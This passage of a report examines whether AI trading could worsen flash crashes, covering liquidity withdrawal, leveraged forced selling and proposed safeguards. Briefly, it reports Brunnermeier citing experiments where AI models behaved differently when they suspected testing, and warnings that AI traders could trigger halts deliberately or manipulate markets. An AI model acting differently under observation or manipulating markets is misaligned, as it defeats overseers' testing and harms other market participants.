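Tokyo's share market had closed before that morning's VIX calculation began, so the extreme reading could not have caused the 12 percent fall there. It could have prompted selling later in the day by funds whose risk systems use the VIX. Todorov and Vilkov warn of such spillovers but do not measure them. The VIX spike matters more to Adrian's argument than the reports about hedge funds, because it shows how the same misleading number could reach many systems at once.

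### Fewer price jumps and rare breakdowns

These three episodes are a poor guide to the everyday effects of automated trading, because Adrian chose them for their extreme price moves. According to the IMF chapter, programs now account for about 70 percent of share trading and more than half of futures trading in the United States. If these programs made markets less stable from day to day, sudden price jumps should have become more common as their use spread.

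IMF staff found that sudden price jumps specific to one company became rarer between 2007 and 2024. They took prices at five-minute intervals for 235 American shares, separated jumps from gradual movements, and treated a jump as company-specific if it did not coincide with one in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. These jumps were more common when a share was hard to trade, which fits the idea that algorithms reduced them by improving liquidity.

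The trend alone cannot prove that algorithms were responsible, because much else changed between 2007 and 2024. The sample also covers the same companies throughout, so it leaves out any that failed or joined the market during that period. Companies that survive for 17 years often grow, which may make their shares easier to trade.

Most of the studies the staff cite nevertheless find that algorithmic trading improves liquidity and helps prices reflect information, although some also find more short-term volatility, particularly after economic news. In the Treasury market, a 2015 study by Bouveret and colleagues found that electronic trading had greatly improved liquidity overall but may have led to rare, extreme shortages. In a 2017 paper with Fleming and Vogt, Adrian found that the presence of high-frequency traders affects market liquidity.

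A market can have fewer ordinary jumps and still suffer a severe breakdown, partly because a rare event barely changes an average. A trading day has 78 five-minute intervals, so 235 shares produce about 4.6 million observations a year. If jumps occurred in half a percent of them, there would be about 23,000 jumps a year. A half-hour crash in which every share jumped in every interval would add only about 1,400. A modest drop in jumps on ordinary days would more than offset that increase in the annual count. The company-specific measure would miss such a crash almost entirely, because it excludes jumps that coincide with a jump in the whole market.

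The same business model can also produce both results. A high-frequency trader earns a little on each of many trades and tries to hold very few shares or contracts at any moment. This makes trading cheap when buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers, since the trader only bridges short gaps between them. When nearly everyone wants to sell, the trader soon reaches its limit and stops buying or starts selling too. This is why Treasury trading in 2014 looked partly healthy, as the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even though little was available at those prices.

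### How far the analogy with AI holds

Conventional programs could already trade thousands of contracts in seconds in 2010, so making them faster would change little in the most liquid markets. AI adds more speed where people used to have to read or make a judgment before trading, so a wave of selling that would once have built up over several minutes could start within seconds.

AI-driven programs would also withdraw under stress, because withdrawal comes from firms' limits on losses and positions as much as from the programs' intelligence. A model that would otherwise keep buying will still stop if it reaches its firm's limit. Firms told IMF staff that AI-driven strategies are subject to the same measures as other algorithms.

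The effect of shared signals depends on how alike the models are. In an LSE article about AI in the stock market, one expert describes the 2010 crash as many algorithms with similar settings triggering one another. Trading records suggest more variety, since high-frequency traders were net buyers early in that crash, and in 2014 some programs sold to others that were buying as prices rose. None of the three events occurred in a market full of similar models, where fewer programs might take the other side of a trade.

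The worst mistake in the 2010 flash crash was that the mutual fund company's program kept selling as buyers disappeared, because its instructions ignored price. A learning system might have detected the collapse and slowed down, so IMF staff include a scenario in which AI reduces the risk of flash crashes. In their opposite scenario, AI makes it easier to bring algorithmic trading to new markets, which then suffer the same sudden loss of liquidity. A learning system can also misjudge a thin market, as the small language model in Tran and Yu's experiment did.

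Adrian's contrast between past coding errors and future parallel reactions fits these cases poorly. The 2010 program ran as instructed, the 2014 investigators found no sign of a system error, and the leading explanation for August 2024 is debt. In all three events, traders made choices that were reasonable individually but harmful in combination. His prediction is more plausible because this mechanism is familiar, but parallel reactions would also be less of a break with the past than he suggests.

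The economist Markus Brunnermeier sees a sharper break. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argues that AI agents are more than sophisticated algorithmic trading because people may be unable to translate the agents' decision rules into human concepts. Investigators could describe the 2010 selling program in one sentence, but it might be impossible to describe an AI agent's reasons for selling that way, which would make its next actions harder to predict. Inquiries can fail even with simpler programs, however. In 2014 the investigators had records accurate to the millisecond and still could not say what started the rally.

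## Liquidity under stress and the safeguards Adrian proposes

How far prices fall in a rush of selling depends on how many buyers stay in the market. Automated traders post many of the buy orders on an ordinary day and can cancel them in a fraction of a second.

### How posted orders disappear

A market can look deeper than it is. A firm that wants to buy 1,000 shares may post an order for 1,000 on each of five exchanges, to improve its chance of finding a seller, and cancel the other four once one fills. Until then, the exchanges show total demand for 5,000 shares, but a large seller would find a buyer for only about 1,000. On a calm day this rarely matters, because most sales are small and firms post new orders as soon as old ones trade.

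When prices start to swing, risk limits reduce the real demand as well. In a Dutch survey cited in the IMF chapter, 14 of 15 energy traders capped the positions their algorithms could take. A firm can reach its limit without losing money. Suppose it will accept a loss of $1 million on a typical bad day. If prices fall 2 percent on such a day, it can hold $50 million of shares. If volatility doubles and the typical fall becomes 4 percent, it can hold only $25 million and has to sell the rest.

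When a firm exceeds its limit and sells, the sales add to the volatility, which may push a second firm over its limit, and then a third. Some strategies shut down. Each limit is sensible for the firm that set it, but when several firms hit their limits together, most of the buyers can disappear.

IMF staff looked for signs of this in US share-trading data. They found that the ratio of cancelled orders to completed trades dropped significantly as expected volatility rose. High-frequency traders normally cancel orders constantly because they replace them whenever the price moves. They also cancel orders as they leave the market, but after that they have none left to cancel, so the ratio falls. Hidden orders, which do not appear on the public screen, became more common as expected volatility rose. Large investors typically use them to avoid moving the price when liquidity is short.

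Both findings are consistent with automated traders withdrawing, but neither is direct evidence of it. The ratio of cancellations to trades can fall even if nobody leaves. For example, 200,000 cancellations and 10,000 trades give a ratio of 20. If trading doubles, as it may in a turbulent market, and cancellations stay the same, the ratio drops to 10. More hidden orders mean that investors are concealing their demand, but a seller could still find some of it. The staff also grouped the data by expected volatility, which cannot show who left or how quickly. A minute-by-minute record of how much each type of firm offered to buy would be better evidence.

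### Whether AI would keep trading

In the chapter's hopeful scenario, AI-driven algorithms work in a wider range of market conditions than simpler ones and withdraw less under stress. A simple program may stop trading whenever volatility passes a set level, because its designer could not say in advance which jumps would be dangerous. A better model might distinguish a company in trouble from a fund selling because it needs cash, and buy from the fund at a discount.

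Raghuram Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”* (2026), raised the same possibility, asking whether AI could provide liquidity while humans panic. Brunnermeier argues that buying during a fall requires some understanding of why prices are falling, so human traders who cannot explain the moves of an AI-driven market will be reluctant to buy. AI would then have to replace the buyers that its own trading had deterred.

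The hopeful scenario also requires firms to let a model keep buying while it loses money, and to have enough capital to do so. They may have less spare capital than before. IMF staff note that as competition from better algorithms removes easy profits, funds may borrow more to earn the same return.

### How borrowing forces sales

Adrian studied this problem long before he spoke about AI. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010), he and the economist Hyun Song Shin found that American investment banks raised their leverage, the ratio of their assets to their own money, in good times and reduced it in bad ones. If an investor with debt does nothing, leverage falls when prices rise, because the investor's own money grows by a larger percentage than the assets. The banks were therefore borrowing to buy more in rising markets and selling in falling ones.

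Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows $900 million to hold $1 billion of assets, so its leverage is ten. If the assets lose 2 percent, they are worth $980 million and the fund still owes $900 million, so its own money falls to $80 million and its leverage rises to 12.25. To return to ten times leverage, it can hold only $800 million of assets, so it must sell $180 million, about 18 percent of its holdings, and repay that much debt.

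The fund must sell more if lenders also demand more margin. If they lower the maximum leverage from ten to eight, the fund can hold only $640 million in assets and must sell $340 million. Sales can also lower prices and force further sales. If the original $180 million of sales lowers the price of the fund's remaining assets by 1 percent, the fund loses another $8 million and must sell $72 million more to stay at ten times leverage.

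The effect on prices depends heavily on how long the fund takes to sell. Suppose investors normally trade $1 billion of these assets in a six-and-a-half-hour day. Sales of $340 million would be about 7 percent of normal trading over five days, but about 13 times normal trading over ten minutes. Over several days, a pension fund can also notice the low price and buy, and the selling fund may find new investors and need to sell less. In ten minutes, the only buyers are those already watching the market, and many of them may be automated traders close to their own limits.

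AI does not change how much a leveraged fund has to sell, but it could shorten the time the selling takes. IMF staff count faster and more automated management of leveraged positions among AI's possible benefits. Selling early limits a single fund's loss, but if many funds sell early, they lose the delays that used to spread out their sales.

### Thin and over-the-counter markets

Adrian's 2017 paper with Fleming and Vogt covered US Treasuries, one of the deepest markets in the world. At Sintra he was worried about thinly traded assets, many of which are sold over the counter, meaning directly between buyer and seller.

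Automated trading has been slow to reach markets such as corporate bonds because the assets vary so much. One company may have many bonds outstanding, each with its own long contract. Generative AI can read the contracts and help write the trading code, so IMF staff think algorithms could spread to corporate bonds and to less technologically advanced trading venues. More traders should improve liquidity on ordinary days, but if the newcomers rely on similar models and withdraw at the same time, few buyers may remain.

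Adrian had doubts about both circuit breakers and kill switches, which cut off a trading program's orders, in these markets. An exchange can halt trading in a share on its own system, but if one bond-trading platform stops, dealers can continue on another or by telephone. Some bonds go days without a trade, so there may be no recent price from which to measure a fall. A dealer who wants to leave can stop answering requests for a price without having to cancel an order.

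The slowness of these markets has offered some protection. In an April 2026 IMF paper on tokenized finance, where digital tokens represent assets and can change hands almost at once, Adrian treated delays in settlement, the exchange of an asset for payment, as shock absorbers. A delay gives buyers time to raise cash. Without it, they may have to sell other assets to pay immediately.

For over-the-counter markets, IMF staff suggest publishing more detailed data on trades, giving dealers stronger incentives to keep quoting prices, and moving more trades to central counterparties. As a last resort, central banks could lend to the banks that make these markets. Brunnermeier points out that traders take more risk when they expect such a rescue.

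### The safeguards and their costs

Adrian and the IMF staff recommend similar safeguards, although the staff give more detail on most of them.

| Safeguard | Adrian | IMF staff (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Prepare them for faster markets (2024) | Recalibrate them or design new ones |
| Margin | Reassess margin and leverage (2024) | Review margin, including in calm periods |
| Central counterparties | Make sure they are resilient (2024) | Review their margin models and how they collect payments |
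| Nonbank disclosure | Find out who nonbanks are, how they fund themselves and what they do (2024) | Require them to identify themselves and disclose relevant information about AI |
| Mapping | Map strategies likely to move together (2026) | Map shared data, models and technology |
| Testing | Include speed, scale and interactions in stress tests (2026) | Test algorithms in controlled environments |

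Circuit breakers give people time to find out what has happened and let slower buyers arrive. Adrian said that new circuit breakers and reporting rules introduced after past flash events had improved markets. If AI makes prices fall faster, existing halts may start too late, but more sensitive ones would interrupt ordinary trading more often. IMF staff also warn that badly designed halts can increase volatility. If trading will stop once an index is down 7 percent, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to hurry when it is down 6 percent. China suspended a new market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after it closed the market early twice in four days. Brunnermeier adds that AI traders could trigger halts on purpose, to shut out rivals or to profit when trading reopens.

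Margin rules do the most good when lenders set them before trouble starts. If the fund in the example could never exceed leverage of five, it would hold $500 million of assets, and a 2 percent fall would force it to sell $40 million instead of $180 million. Raising margin after the fall does immediate harm, since cutting the fund's maximum leverage from ten to eight added $160 million to its sales. IMF staff therefore want authorities to review margin levels in calm periods and to look for ways to stop requirements from jumping with volatility. But higher margins tie up more cash in each position, so some firms will trade less and liquidity may be a little worse on ordinary days.

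A central counterparty protects traders from one another's failure. It collects cash from those whose positions have lost value and pays it to those whose positions have gained. If prices move further in ten minutes than the counterparty expected in a day, a failed member's deposit may not cover the loss. Larger deposits and more frequent collections make the counterparty safer but take cash from its members when they can least afford it, as happened in Japan in August 2024. IMF staff also want traders to prepare for these demands for cash, because a firm with cash ready does not have to sell assets to raise it.

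Disclosure would help authorities see where forced sales might come from. Nonbanks hold over half of the world's financial assets and generally face lighter requirements than banks to explain their models. IMF staff propose giving every large trader a unique identifier and requiring it to report its activities to its broker, through which authorities could monitor them. A supervisor might then notice that several funds had borrowed to buy the same bonds. But firms have commercial reasons to reveal little about their strategies, and a list of holdings does not show how a model will trade next.

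Mapping addresses that gap more directly. The staff would ask firms which data, models and suppliers they depend on, while Adrian wants to know which strategies are likely to move together. Firms' answers may not show this, because two funds can use the same language model and make opposite trades, or use different models and both sell on the same news. Price data from calm periods may not show it either, since some strategies move together only once they reach their limits.

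Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. He concluded that differences in design and training weaken coordination among AI systems. The example is weak evidence about trading, which offers far fewer options than rewriting a verse. A trader who receives bad news mostly chooses between buying, selling and waiting, so three models could describe a profit warning in different words and still all sell.

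Stress tests could examine such reactions before a crisis. A simple test applies the same shock to every firm to see whether it would survive. The fund in the example would pass, because it would still have $80 million after the 2 percent fall. Adrian's version would also include the $180 million of sales that follow and their effect on everyone else. It would need a realistic account of how the models behave, which may be hard to get because firms can replace their models quickly. Brunnermeier also cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they had clues that they were being tested.

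### Other officials and economists

Sarah Breeden, who spoke at Sintra on the same day, shares Adrian's worry about AI agents reacting in unison, but she considered AI's growing cyber capabilities the more immediate danger to financial stability. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said firms still seemed to use autonomous AI in trading mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She suggested exploring whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

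The Bank of England has also begun work on the kind of testing Adrian recommends. It is working with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on experimental simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden told a parliamentary committee about the Bank's tests in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

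Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a similar warning in November in *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. Barr also said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Reuters also reports that 87 percent of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a notable financial risk, but this is weak support for the warning about trading, because the worries it lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI profits.

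Barr's proposed safeguards are for AI agents that move customers' bank deposits, rather than for trading programs. *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that he called for explicit consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. If many of these agents responded to the same signal, they could empty a bank within minutes, a danger similar to a flash crash. Technical limits might also help in trading, but consent checks would add little because a trading firm has already authorised its own program.

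Brunnermeier disagrees with Adrian and Breeden about how much an emergency stop can achieve. He acknowledges that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, but calls the kill switch partly an illusion. Turning off AI traders would leave some firms with half-finished hedges, set off margin calls and remove most of the market's liquidity, which human traders could not replace. He would create two separate markets, one for fast AI trading and one for slow, simple orders, so that people could still trade if the fast market failed. He is willing to accept lower liquidity on normal days in return. The slow market would need enough buyers and sellers to set its own price, because if its users copied prices from the fast market, a crash there would spread immediately.

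Views also differ on human approval. Most of the firms that IMF staff consulted in 2024 considered it essential to keep a person involved. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person for every action. Brunnermeier would require approval for decisions above a certain size. He admits, however, that people who receive too many requests will approve them automatically, and that nobody can properly judge a trade they do not understand.

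Rajan is the most cautious about new rules and thinks changes like those Brunnermeier suggests need more experience and debate. He agrees that correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger, citing portfolio insurance in the 1987 crash, when many institutions followed formulas for selling as prices fell. But he notes that finance already has ways to deal with traders nobody fully understands, including requirements for capital, collateral and margin, and limits on leverage. Supervisors could tighten these without working out how each model makes decisions. Tighter requirements would reduce forced sales by funds like the one in the example, but would do much less to stop funds without debts from all selling on the same news.
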